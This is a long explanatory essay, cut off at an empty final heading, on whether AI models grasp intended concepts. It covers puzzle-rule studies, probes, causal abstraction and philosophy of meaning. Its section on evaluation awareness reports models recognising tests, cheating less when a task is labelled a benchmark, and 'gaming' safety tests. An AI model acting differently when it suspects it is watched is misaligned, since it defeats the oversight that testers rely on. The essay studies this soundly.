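If a model states the rule it followed to solve a problem, researchers can check whether it got the right answer for the intended reason. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested this with ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles built around 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside". Each puzzle shows a few examples of coloured grids before and after a transformation, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The researchers gave the puzzles to o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 as tables of digits, with each digit representing a colour. They then sorted the models' stated rules into intended rules, unintended rules that also fit the examples, and wrong rules.

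In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the colours that occur least often and pick the one with the second-smallest digit. This rule fit every demonstration and gave the right answer for the new grid, so anyone scoring only the answers would have credited Claude with the concept "middle".

With reasoning and programming tools, o3 solved 75.6% of the puzzles, compared with 73% for people in an earlier study. But o3 gave an unintended or wrong rule for about 27% of its correct grids. The share was about the same for Gemini, about 19% for Claude and about 7% for people.

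The human figure is uncertain because Beger and colleagues couldn't classify the rules behind about 19% of people's correct answers. If all of those rules were also unintended, the human share would rise from 7% to about 26%, close to o3's 27%. That is unlikely, but the real difference may well be smaller than the reported one. People also saw the puzzles as pictures, so they had no digits to sort by. Beger and colleagues reply that the high scores cited as evidence of humanlike reasoning in models were also achieved on digits.

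When the models received pictures, their accuracy instead understated how often they found the intended rule. o3 stated the rule for 40.0% of the puzzles but got only 29.2% of the grids right. For Gemini, the figures were 23.5% and 5.8%. The models sometimes failed to apply a rule they had found, perhaps because they had trouble with details such as the size of a grid.

A model may state a rule other than the one it used. Beger and colleagues checked by hand and found that the grid followed from the stated rule in over 90% of the cases they examined. This is reassuring when the grid is wrong, because few rules lead to any particular wrong grid. But the intended rule and Claude's rule about digits both give the right colour, so when the grid is correct, a model could have used one rule, stated the other and still passed the check.

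The models' rules also varied from run to run. When Beger and colleagues repeated 48 of the puzzles three times, a model's rule fell into the same class all three times in only about 55% of cases. The overall percentages stayed stable, but one run isn't enough to tell which rule a model "has" for a given puzzle.

### Have newer models closed the gap?

The best models now almost always follow a definition supplied in the prompt. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) reports a test of 1,244 items that give a familiar term a new meaning, much as the altered-rule tasks changed the base for addition. GPT-6-astra followed the stated meaning on 99.8% of the items and GPT-5.6-terra on 95.0%, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so on only 63.0%.

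The evidence is less favourable where models have to work out the rule for themselves. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested five models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, on 400 well-known puzzles of the ConceptARC type. Besides solving each puzzle, a model had to use its rule in five ways:

- write a program that carries it out
- judge whether five new pairs of grids obey it
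- invent a new pair
- repair a faulty pair
- work backwards from an output to a possible input

The models solved between 63% and 89% of the puzzles in the usual way but passed all five further tests on only 21% to 58%. On 50 new puzzles written for the study, they passed all five on 1% to 8%.

Much of this drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five tests. A model that passed each test 85% of the time would pass all five only 44% of the time if its successes were independent. Every model passed all five more often than independence would predict, by 7 to 19 percentage points on the well-known puzzles. So the abilities go together to some extent, although differences in puzzle difficulty alone would also produce this pattern.

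Beger, Yi and Mitchell also looked at puzzles where a model's program handled the original examples correctly but another of its answers was wrong. On the well-known puzzles, the wrong answer agreed with the program only 21% of the time. They take this as evidence that models contradict rules they have stated correctly. But a wrong answer must conflict with a program that implements the true rule, so the other 79% could include ordinary mistakes in applying the rule. The 21% may be more interesting, because in many of those cases the program probably implemented a different rule that fit the original examples but departed from the intended one on new grids, and the model applied that rule consistently.

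Most of the models ran with little reasoning effort, and the study did not formally compare them with people. The team kept a new puzzle if at least one of the two or three colleagues who tried it solved it, so some people would fail these puzzles too.

Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, tested whether models can apply one rule repeatedly. They generated 1,600 new puzzles, each with ten test grids, and gave them to open-weight models. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got at least one grid right in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%, so a test with a single grid can greatly overstate how often a model has the rule. However, the model got 63.5% of all grids right. If those successes had been scattered at random, it would have got all ten right in only about 1% of puzzles, so it evidently had a usable rule for many puzzles.

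Models can also describe a correct strategy without acting on it. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) tested two small models on problems in which competing sellers choose locations. GPT-4.1-mini described a correct strategy in 19% to 33% of cases, depending on the prompt, but carried one out in only one of 135. With one kind of prompt, GPT-5-mini described a correct strategy in 25.9% of cases and carried one out equally often. The study says this closes the gap between describing and acting, but it also reports that the model failed to act on a correct description in 14.8% of cases, so some of its correct actions must have come with incorrect descriptions.

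### Predicting orbits without Newton

Another sign that someone has a concept is that they can use it to learn something new from a few examples. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler could predict the positions of planets from the geometry of their orbits. Isaac Newton's laws gave the same predictions and also the force on each planet. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits has learned Newton's laws.

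They trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions, each from a different solar system. Its predictions for new systems were almost perfect, with an R² (the share of the variation that the predictions account for) above 0.9999. They then made 100 small datasets in which the quantity to predict was a simple function of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which determine an orbit in Newton's theory. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the network on each dataset and examined how the copies extrapolated, a method they call an inductive-bias probe.

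If the network had organised its knowledge as Newton did, it should have made similar predictions for situations in which those quantities are similar. But it often made different predictions for such situations, and similar predictions for situations that were very different.

Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the gravitational force, which Newton's law gives as

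$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2},$$

where *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> are the two masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. A program then searched for the formula that best described the network's predictions. It found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, including a force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*<sub>1</sub>)). When the researchers gave a simpler model the true masses and positions, the same search recovered Newton's law.

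Such a search will return a strange formula for any sufficiently bad set of predictions, so the strange formulas shouldn't be treated as laws the network had learned. The network might also have been unable to learn the right law, because a planet's own mass hardly affects its path around a much heavier sun. A network can therefore predict orbits almost perfectly without that mass, which the right law requires.

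Two further experiments largely answer this second point. In one, the researchers scaled the forces in our solar system so that the masses no longer mattered and gave the network the true force at 1% of the points. Its predictions at the other points were still poor. In the other, they trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion. The results were nearly the same.

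With the board game Othello, the probe also suggested what the networks had learned instead. Two sequences of moves are in the same state if they lead to the same board. Let φ(*x*) be the board after sequence *x*, and *m*<sub>*D*</sub>(*x*) the yes-or-no answer that a network gives after fine-tuning on a small dataset *D*. The probe measures two things:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{respecting state: }&P\big(m_D(x)=m_D(x')\mid\phi(x)=\phi(x')\big),\\ \text{distinguishing state: }&1-P\big(m_D(x)=m_D(x')\mid\phi(x)\neq\phi(x')\big).\end{aligned}$$

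A network needs one score for respecting states and another for distinguishing them, because a network that always answered "yes" would respect every state and distinguish none. The scores are rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A transformer trained on 20 million games scored 0.70 and 0.62, while one that had not been trained on any games scored 0.71 and 0.84. After training on games, four other kinds of network became better at respecting the board but worse at distinguishing boards.

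The networks tended to confuse boards that allow the same next moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to draw the whole board, it often drew a wrong board that had the same legal moves as the right one. The network was originally trained only to predict the next move, and it could do that equally well without distinguishing between boards that have the same legal moves.

The probe can only test a candidate that someone has proposed, such as Newtonian mechanics or the Othello board. It measures what a network learns easily from new data, which may differ from what the network relies on before fine-tuning. The networks tested were also specialised, so the results don't show that a language model trained on physics textbooks would fail in the same way.

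### What fine-tuning on generated questions teaches

Fine-tuning can also show that a test is easier than it looks. CLadder, a program released in 2023, generates yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. It can produce new questions indefinitely, so a model can't pass just by memorising the answers. Many researchers have taken high scores on it as evidence that language models can reason about causes.

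Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, found that the questions CLadder generates contain shortcuts. Many of them state how common an outcome is with and without some treatment, and ask whether the treatment makes the outcome more likely. Comparing the two rates nearly always gives the right answer in these questions, although it isn't a reliable method in general. If doctors give a drug mainly to the sickest patients, for example, those who take it may die more often even though it saves lives. The test therefore has almost no diagnostic cases, in which "caused by the treatment" and its rival, "more common among the treated", give different answers.

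A random forest, a simple classifier that combines many decision trees, reached 87% accuracy using superficial features of the text. Clarke and colleagues then fine-tuned four open language models that had probably never seen CLadder questions. Before fine-tuning, the models scored between 52% and 64%, compared with 50% for guessing. After 2,000 examples all four exceeded 80%, and after 16,000 they exceeded 94%.

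These scores are consistent with the models having learned to reason about causes, but no held-out test from the same generator can settle whether they did. All four models improved at roughly the same rate, even though the largest had about ten times as many parameters as the smallest. Clarke and colleagues argue that this would be expected of models learning superficial patterns but not of models learning to reason. Their argument is suggestive rather than conclusive, since the models' final scores are higher than the random forest's.

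Leading commercial models score above 90% on CLadder. When Clarke and colleagues removed the description of what causes what, which a formal solution requires, the accuracy of five such models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When they removed the probabilities, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. These results are better evidence about the test than about the models, as with the visual questions that models answered without the images. It is harder to attribute a result for GPT-5.2 to the test. On one question that the model had always answered correctly, deleting "hard" from "hard-working" made it almost always wrong.

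Clarke and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that commercial models learned CLadder's patterns from copies of its questions in their training data. They can't check this because the companies don't publish that data. Their results on CounterBench, a separate test of causal reasoning with similar wording, complicate this explanation. The commercial models scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, no better than guessing, while the random forest trained on CLadder scored 79.1%. If the commercial models had been using the same shortcuts as the random forest, they should have done well on CounterBench too. They therefore seem to use neither a general grasp of causation nor the patterns the forest found when they answer CLadder's questions.

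## Can looking inside a model settle which concept it has?

Most of the tests described so far infer a model's concept from its answers. That inference has limits even with unlimited data on the model's behaviour in familiar situations. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate these limits in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*.

### What behaviour leaves open

Bellot and colleagues assume that an AI system acts as if it had a world model, a set of cause-and-effect rules that predict what each decision would lead to. In the familiar environment these predictions are correct, and the system always makes the decision with the best predicted result. An observer sees the decisions and their outcomes but not the world model.

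In their main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. Doctors now want to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which brings everyone's blood pressure to a level that 40% of patients have naturally. The table gives recoveries as a share of all patients.

| Patients | Recover with A | Recover with B |
|---|---|---|
| The 40% who already have that blood pressure | 20% | 40% |
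| The other 60%, once the second drug has changed theirs | anywhere from 0% to 60% | anywhere from 0% to 60% |

Nobody has seen the 60% of patients at the new blood pressure, so two world models can fit all the data and still disagree about these patients. In one, treatment A cures all of them and B cures none, so A cures 80% of patients overall and B cures 40%. In the other, B cures all of them and A cures none, so B cures 100% overall and A cures 20%. The observer doesn't know which world model the AI has, so they can't predict which treatment it will choose.

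Let *s* be the share of patients who already have the new blood pressure, and *D* the lead of B over A among them, counted as a share of all patients. In this example, the overall advantage Δ that the AI expects from B must satisfy

$$D-(1-s)\;\le\;\Delta\;\le\;D+(1-s).$$

With *D* = 0.2 and *s* = 0.4, the range runs from −0.4 to 0.8. No other analysis of the same behaviour could narrow it, because each end corresponds to a world model that fits the data. With the same lead of 0.2, the observer could rule out A only if more than 80% of patients already had the new blood pressure.

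If the observer knows that something about blood pressure will change but not what, the range for Δ is −1 to 1, whatever the data. The range also widens if the AI has learned a rival concept of recovery. If the AI's measure counts as recovered at least 90% of the patients who really recover, Bellot and colleagues can guarantee only that Δ lies between −0.64 and 0.82. If there is no known link between the two measures, observing the AI's behaviour again doesn't narrow the range at all.

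No amount of observation can settle some questions. Under one definition of fairness, an AI's decisions are fair if, according to its world model, the same patient would have done equally well as a member of another group. The range of possible differences between those two outcomes is always 1 wide, because nobody ever sees the same patient in both groups. So an observer can never conclude from behaviour alone that the AI's decisions are close to fair according to its world model.

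Behavioural evidence can still help. Bellot and colleagues prove that it gives narrower ranges when it comes from several environments, including some where experimenters have set the relevant variables themselves. The misplaced coins in CoinRun provided evidence of this kind.

### Models that recognise tests

Testers can't find out whether a model has the concept "behaves well" or "behaves well when tested" simply by writing more test cases, because the two concepts agree on every test that the model recognises as a test. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, misbehaves in 10% of the conversations it takes to be real, and recognises 90% of tests. Testers will then see misbehaviour in 1% of their tests, a tenth of the rate in real use.

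Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark in which nine leading models judged whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. The best AUC was 0.83, and 0.95 for transcripts of models working as agents. Guessing would give 0.5. The scores depend on how testers word the question, and they measure whether a model can recognize a test when asked, not whether it considers the possibility unprompted. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from recognizing almost no tests to nearly matching American models within months.

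Making tests more realistic can only partly keep a model from suspecting that it is being tested. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that many of the dangers it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that nobody yet gives to models. A model that knew this could reasonably suspect a test from the task alone.

Recognising a test matters here only if it changes what the model does. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong author peralice (2026) gave two of Anthropic's models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut the rate of cheating from 34% to 7% in Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% in the earlier Fable 5.1. The two versions make a good diagnostic pair because they differ only in that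 line. But peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers only one task and one added line, chosen as the most telling change from an earlier post. Fable 5.2 may also have suspected a test without the line, in which case it would cheat more than 34% of the time in real use.

In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, another LessWrong author, cheema (2026), discusses Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, evidence from inside the model linked a choice it made to its treating the situation as a test, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how those choices differed from what the model would otherwise have done.

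Testers often search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses this method but notes that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it. That is one reason to examine the network itself. Another is that, in the audit for a hidden objective, the only team that failed lacked access to the model's weights and training data.

### What a probe measures

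A probe is a small classifier that predicts a concept from a network's activations, the lists of numbers that its layers compute. To build one, researchers run the network on labeled inputs and record the list *h* at a chosen layer. They then fit weights *w* and a constant *b* so that

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

is close to 1 when the concept applies and close to 0 when it doesn't. Finally, they check the probe on inputs they held back.

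*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that such probes separated test prompts from ordinary ones in all six open models studied, with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer. So the activations contain some information about the difference, but they may contain it without the model ever using it, just as the chest X-rays contained information about the hospital. The probe may also be detecting something that merely accompanies tests, such as tidy formatting.

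A probe also learns from labeled cases, so if those cases fit more than one concept, the probe may detect a concept other than the intended one.

### Alice, Bob and the truth

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) studied this ambiguity in probes for truth in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 sets of yes-or-no questions, which gave 96 models. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contained Bob. For addition problems, Bob's mistake was to raise the first digit of the sum by one, so with Bob in the prompt a model should accept 31 + 45 = 86 and reject 76. For sentence pairs, Bob's rule was to look for negation words in the hypothesis, the same shortcut that human writers' habits had introduced into the SNLI training data.

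A probe trained only on prompts with Alice might learn to detect the correct answer or the answer the model is about to give. These nearly always agree when Alice is in the prompt but differ when Bob is, so testing the probe on prompts with Bob can show which one it detects.

Whether a probe learned to indicate the correct answer or the model's output depended on the layer. In the middle layers, probes mostly kept indicating the correct answer when Bob was in the prompt and the model's output was wrong. In later layers, they sometimes matched the output instead. A good score on Alice's prompts was a poor guide to which a probe would do on Bob's, at least for probes trained on labels.

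In the hardest test, Mallen and colleagues trained probes only on Alice's easy questions and applied them to Bob's hard ones. The best of these probes had an AUC of 0.79 against the truth. A probe trained to give Bob's answers scored 0.53, and one trained on correct answers to Alice's questions scored 0.87, so the best transferred probe closed about three-quarters of the gap between them. When the switch from Alice to Bob did not also bring harder questions, the best method closed 89% of the gap. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) reports AUCs above 0.7 for the same kind of transfer in networks with other designs.

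The information was almost as strong in Bob's prompts as in Alice's. A probe trained on the correct answers in Bob's prompts scored 0.862, compared with 0.867 in Alice's. Most of the shortfall therefore came from transferring the probe to new cases.

These results are encouraging, but Mallen and colleagues knew the right answers to Bob's questions, so they could see that earlier layers transferred better and adopt a rule for choosing among layers. If a model knew more than its developers, nobody could check whether that rule still worked. Alice was also always right, so "what Alice would say" is another candidate concept that matches the truth in both kinds of prompt. Telling the two apart would require questions that Alice gets wrong.

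Besides using probes, Mallen and colleagues recorded the models' normal activity on Alice's easy questions and flagged departures from it. This distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUC of up to 0.95. It worked less well on the sets where the models had barely learned Bob's mistakes, so it was probably detecting more than Bob's name.

### Changing the representation

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives three conditions for part of a system to represent a property. The part must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for its task, and it must be possible for the part to misrepresent the property. A probe tests only whether the part carries the information. To test whether the system uses it, researchers change the supposed representation and check whether the output changes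 as it should.

Geiger and colleagues discuss a task with two pairs of pictures, where the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. A stepwise program compares the pictures in each pair and then checks whether the two results are the same. A direct program works out the answer from all four pictures at once, and also records whether the first pair matches but never uses the record. The programs give the same answer on every possible input, so no behavioural test can tell them apart, and a probe would find "the first pair matches" in both. But reversing that value mid-run changes the stepwise program's answer and not the direct program's.

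Causal abstraction applies the same idea to a network. Researchers state an algorithm, propose which part of the activations holds each of its intermediate values, and test the proposal by swapping:

1. They run the network on an input where both pairs match, and it answers "yes".
2. They run it on an input where the second pair doesn't match, and record the activations that supposedly hold the result of that comparison.
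3. They run the original input again, but insert the recorded activations.
4. They check whether the network now answers "no", as the stepwise program would after the same swap.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree. Networks usually spread a value over many neurons, so researchers often rotate the coordinates of the activations before looking for it. In earlier work, Geiger and others found the stepwise algorithm in a trained network this way, after failing to find it in any set of individual neurons.

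### Any algorithm in any network

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) went beyond rotations and allowed the mapping to be any reversible function. They proved that, under fairly mild conditions, any algorithm for a task then counts as an abstraction of any network that solves the task. The main conditions are that every layer preserves all the information about the input, that its activations can produce every possible answer, and that the network is large enough for the algorithm to fit. The stepwise and direct programs would both match the same network perfectly, so the match could not distinguish between them.

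This works because each list of activations still identifies the input it came from, so an unrestricted mapping can assign that list whatever intermediate value the algorithm requires. Lewis used the same freedom to define a predicate *F* that made any theory simple.

Sutter and colleagues used sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, who must be Juana. With a flexible enough mapping, they reached 100% interchange accuracy on language models with random weights. Those models can't do the task at all, so the accuracy must have come from the mapping. Accuracy was low when the test sentences used names that weren't in the sentences used to fit the mapping.

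Mappings limited to rotations and reflections gave more plausible results. In a model with 410 million parameters, their accuracy rose during training roughly as the model learned the task. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to take this as evidence that the simpler mapping finds something real, but say they can't justify that intuition formally. Even these mappings sometimes scored higher than the model itself.

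Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem. They are even willing to say that a network implements an algorithm under an unrestricted mapping, because the mapping gives control over the network on the inputs it covers. But they think such a mapping explains little. People want to know what a network will do with new inputs or after more training, and a mapping can help with that only if it uses parts of the network that would handle new inputs in the same way. If a network really compares pairs, it should be able to compare arrows as well as faces once it can distinguish up arrows from down arrows. Geiger and colleagues cite work in which values found with linear mappings helped to predict behaviour on unfamiliar versions of a task, such as one with prices in Turkish lira. They don't claim that linear mappings are always the right restriction.

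This reply seems right, but it means that looking inside a model can settle less than hoped. A mapping is itself a rule fitted to a finite set of cases, so researchers have to test it on cases where rival algorithms predict different results.

It also leaves open how to interpret mistakes. If a network treats one mismatched pair as a match, it may have the concept "same" and misrepresent that pair, or it may have a rival concept that includes the pair. The rival concept fits the network's activity perfectly, but Geiger and colleagues suggest two reasons for sometimes preferring "same". The larger system may treat the answer as an error and tend to correct it, or "same", as the simpler description, may predict more.

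### Do different models end up alike?

If models with different designs and training data developed similar internal representations, that might suggest their concepts reflect the world rather than their particular training sets. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that models' representations are converging in this way as models grow, and called this the Platonic representation hypothesis.

One way to measure the similarity of two models is to give both the same *n* items, find each item's *k* nearest neighbours in each model's activations, and count how many neighbours the two lists share. Unrelated models would share a fraction *k*/(*n* − 1) of neighbours by chance, or about 1% with 1,000 items and ten neighbours. Other measures compare all the distances at once, and the score expected by chance rises with the width of the networks. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) add in *Revisiting the Platonic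 Representation Hypothesis* that researchers often report the best match over all pairs of layers, which gives deeper networks more chances at a high score.

They corrected for both effects by shuffling the items in one model, so that a cow might be paired with a teapot in the other, and measuring how similar the models looked by chance. After the correction, the growth in overall similarity largely disappeared, but models still agreed about which items are neighbours. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that correcting a maximum over layers can remove a real trend, so overall convergence remains an open question.

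Even strong convergence wouldn't show that models share the intended concept. A network may represent a photograph of a cow as similar to photographs of sheep because the animals are all farm animals or because they all stand on grass, and two networks that relied on grass would agree about which photographs are similar. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes a similar objection, that similarity alone doesn't determine what a representation is about. Like agreement between training runs with different seeds, convergence makes models more likely to succeed and fail on the same cases.

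### One skull, two networks

Conversely, networks with the same outputs may work in very different ways. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) examines a case where every output can be checked. Visitors to a website called Picbreeder bred images by choosing which ones would be the parents of the next generation. Each image is produced by a small network that takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, so the finished picture shows all of the network's outputs. Kumar and colleagues used gradient descent, the usual training method, to train a second network of the same design to reproduce one of these images, a skull, and the two skulls look identical.

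Kumar and colleagues could also draw each neuron's activity as a picture. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the intermediate pictures are a disorderly patchwork, and symmetry appears only in the final layer. Changing a single weight in the bred network might open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while doing so in the trained network produced meaningless distortions. They call the trained network's organisation fractured, because it represents one regularity in several disconnected pieces, and entangled, because pieces that should be independent affect each other.

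Kumar and colleagues still found disorder when they tried other coordinates and changes in random directions. Other coordinates might have revealed hidden order, as they did when Geiger and others rotated the coordinates and found the stepwise algorithm.

It is much less clear that large models are like this. The trained network learned a single finished picture, while the bred one descended from many images that people had selected. For language models, Kumar and colleagues offer examples such as GPT-3 correctly adding up pencils, pens and erasers but getting the same sum wrong for chickens, ducks and geese. They concede that such signs fade in larger models, but argue that the fractures may remain inside them. That may be so, but then only evidence from inside the models, not better behaviour, could count against their hypothesis.

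The two skull networks produce the same output for every pixel, so they share a concept if sharing one means giving the same outputs. But they compute those outputs differently, and the difference would show as soon as someone trained them further, for instance to draw the skull with its mouth open.

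## Who decides what a concept says about a new case?

Every test described so far needs a right answer for the new case. In CoinRun the game's code determined the answer, and for the five-legged dog anyone could count the legs. But developers also want models to apply concepts such as "honest" and "manipulative" to situations nobody has faced before, where neither method works. If people's past use of a word doesn't settle how it applies to a new case, a tester has no basis for marking the model's answer right or wrong.

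### Plus and quus

The American philosopher Saul Kripke raised the most radical doubt of this kind in a 1982 book on Wittgenstein. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out the argument. Suppose someone has never added a number as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, they answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" they have always meant another function, quus:

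$$x\oplus y=\begin{cases}x+y & \text{if } x \text{ and } y \text{ are both below } 57,\\ 5 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Every sum they have ever done fits both functions. If they meant quus, the answer that keeps to their past meaning is 5.

Goodman's riddle about "grue" is about which prediction the evidence supports. Kripke's sceptic asks what made it true that the person meant addition, and grants them perfect memory and full knowledge of their own mind and behaviour, so more evidence won't help. The person also can't cite an instruction they were following, such as "count both heaps together", because they learned "count" from a finite number of cases too, and it could also have a quus-like meaning.

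Even if the person was disposed to say 125 all along, that doesn't establish that they meant addition. Nobody is disposed to answer sums with numbers too long to read in a lifetime, so the sceptic can redefine quus to differ from addition only for those sums. People are also disposed to make mistakes. Someone who always forgets to carry will say that 19 + 19 is 28, and if her dispositions fixed her meaning, 28 would be correct. Kripke also objects that a disposition concerns what someone will say, whereas meaning addition concerns what they should say. The same difficulty arises for a trained network, because even a complete list of its outputs, including those for inputs nobody has tried, would not show which were mistakes.

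Simon Blackburn defended the view that dispositions determine what a person means. He pointed out that a glass on Earth is disposed to break if struck on Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before it got there. Similarly, people may be disposed to add numbers they will never reach. Paul Boghossian replied that the glass would be the same on Alpha Centauri, but a person might need a brain the size of the universe to do the largest sums. What she would do with such a brain doesn't show what she is disposed to do now, just as being able to beat Magnus Carlsen with it wouldn't show that she has the potential to be a chess champion. Jared Warren's more recent version counts only the answers someone steadily gives when clear-headed. This excludes mistakes caused by drink or tiredness, but the remaining answers are still consistent with her meaning some other function and applying it wrongly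 every time.

Lewis appealed to naturalness, as he did for "green". He argued that quaddition is "worse by a disjunction" because it treats large numbers differently from small ones, which makes it a less eligible meaning. Boghossian doubts that one notion of naturalness can cover both physical properties and mathematical functions.

Kripke himself worked out a "sceptical solution" on Wittgenstein's behalf, which accepts that there is no such fact and asks what talk of meaning is for. People say that Jones means addition when his answers agree with theirs often enough, and this helps them, for example, to choose a grocer. The usual objection is that "Jones means addition" must itself have rules for its correct use, and the sceptic can raise the same doubt about those. Other philosophers hold that meaning addition is a basic fact that nothing simpler explains. Kripke thought this left the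 fact completely mysterious, and they reply that he merely assumed it had to be reducible. (He never endorsed the sceptical argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* points out. He presented it as it had struck him.)

I think the practical threat is small for addition, since everyone answers 125 and a tester can use that answer without knowing what makes it correct.

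 This convenience runs out when people give different answers, or don't know what to say.

### Cases that a word leaves open

In 1945 the philosopher Friedrich Waismann imagined going next door to check that there was a cat in the room. He sees it, pats it and hears it purr. Later the creature grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. Waismann thought that nothing in the use of "cat" settles whether this is a cat with extraordinary properties or a member of a new species, and he called this feature of the word open texture. In *Open Texture and Analyticity*, Shapiro and Roberts (2019) define a word as having open texture if there could be an object for which neither the word's established use nor the non-linguistic facts determine whether the word applies.

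Open texture differs from ordinary vagueness, which people can reduce by drawing a line, for instance by agreeing to call a man tall if he is at least 1.835 metres. Nobody can draw the missing lines for "cat" in advance, because nobody knows where they will be needed. It also differs from ignorance:

| Question | Why nobody can answer yet | What would supply an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the ring in this sealed box gold? | The answer is settled, but nobody has looked | Opening the box and testing the ring |
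| Is a man of 1.80 metres tall? | People use the word loosely | Agreeing on a cut-off |
| Is a woman who carries another woman's embryo its mother? | The word's users took for granted that the same woman does both | A decision, or new terms such as "gestational mother" |

Many philosophers would say that words for natural kinds, such as "gold", have no open texture. On a view associated with Kripke and Hilary Putnam, "gold" applies to whatever shares the underlying nature of the usual samples. Waismann's example is a metal that passes every test for gold but gives off a new kind of radiation. On this view, the metal would already be gold or not, and scientists would have to discover which. Shapiro and Roberts reply that people classify for many purposes. A cook groups tomatoes with lettuce and a biologist groups them with oranges, and it isn't obvious which words follow scientific classification.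 Waismann himself asks whether one could be certain about the cat, which sounds like a question about knowledge, and *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticises him for not properly separating such questions from questions about meaning.

The distinction matters for testing. A model can be wrong about an answer that is settled but unknown, and the testers then need better investigators to find it. If the answer is open, a model makes no mistake whether it calls the giant creature a cat or refuses to, and a tester who puts the case in the answer key is adding to the concept.

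### How many concepts of a finch?

People may also have concepts that are settled but differ from person to person. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, tried to count the different concepts people have of ten common animals and ten American politicians. They assigned each of 1,799 people one word, such as "finch", and 36 pairs of other items from the same list. For each pair, such as a whale and a penguin, the person chose which was more similar to a finch and guessed how many people in 100 would agree. Every question appeared twice, and people repeated their answer 88% of the time.

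A statistical model then sorted the people into groups with similar answers. It added groups only when the answers justified them, and it allowed for the 12% of answers that people changed. It found 5 to 13 variants of each animal concept and 9 to 19 of each politician concept.

To estimate how many variants the sample had missed, the researchers borrowed a method that ecologists use to count species. If many groups contain only one person, there are probably others that nobody in the sample belongs to. In its basic form, the estimate is

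$$S+\frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2},$$

where *S* is the number of groups found, *n* the number of people, and *f*<sub>1</sub> and *f*<sub>2</sub> the number of groups with one and two members. Ten groups, of which four have one member and two have two, would suggest about four more. A refined version put the number of variants in the population at roughly 5 to 50, depending on the word. In a second experiment, 1,000 people answered questions such as "Is a finch smart?", and the estimates were similar, at 6 to 66. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery, but they were divided over whether seals are graceful.

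The chance that two random people belonged to the same group was between 14% and 70% for the animals and between 13% and 33% for the politicians. People greatly overestimated agreement. They typically expected about two-thirds of the others to share their answer, whether almost nobody did or as many as 80% did.

These groups may differ in what they associate with a concept but not in what they apply it to. Two people can disagree about whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin and still pick out exactly the same birds as finches. The participants also answered both rounds in one sitting, and might have been less consistent a month later. The finding that people overestimate agreement doesn't depend on how one counts concepts, and it is the more worrying finding for anyone who writes an answer key alone.

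The claim that a model "shares the human concept" is therefore incomplete unless we say whose concept we mean. A model could match one person's concept of manipulation and not another's, and taking a majority vote doesn't remove the problem. Suppose three people judge whether flattery, guilt and false urgency are manipulative, and each says that a different one is not. Each tactic is then labeled manipulative by a vote of two to one, so a model trained on the majority labels would learn a concept that none of the three people holds.

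### Matching what people say now

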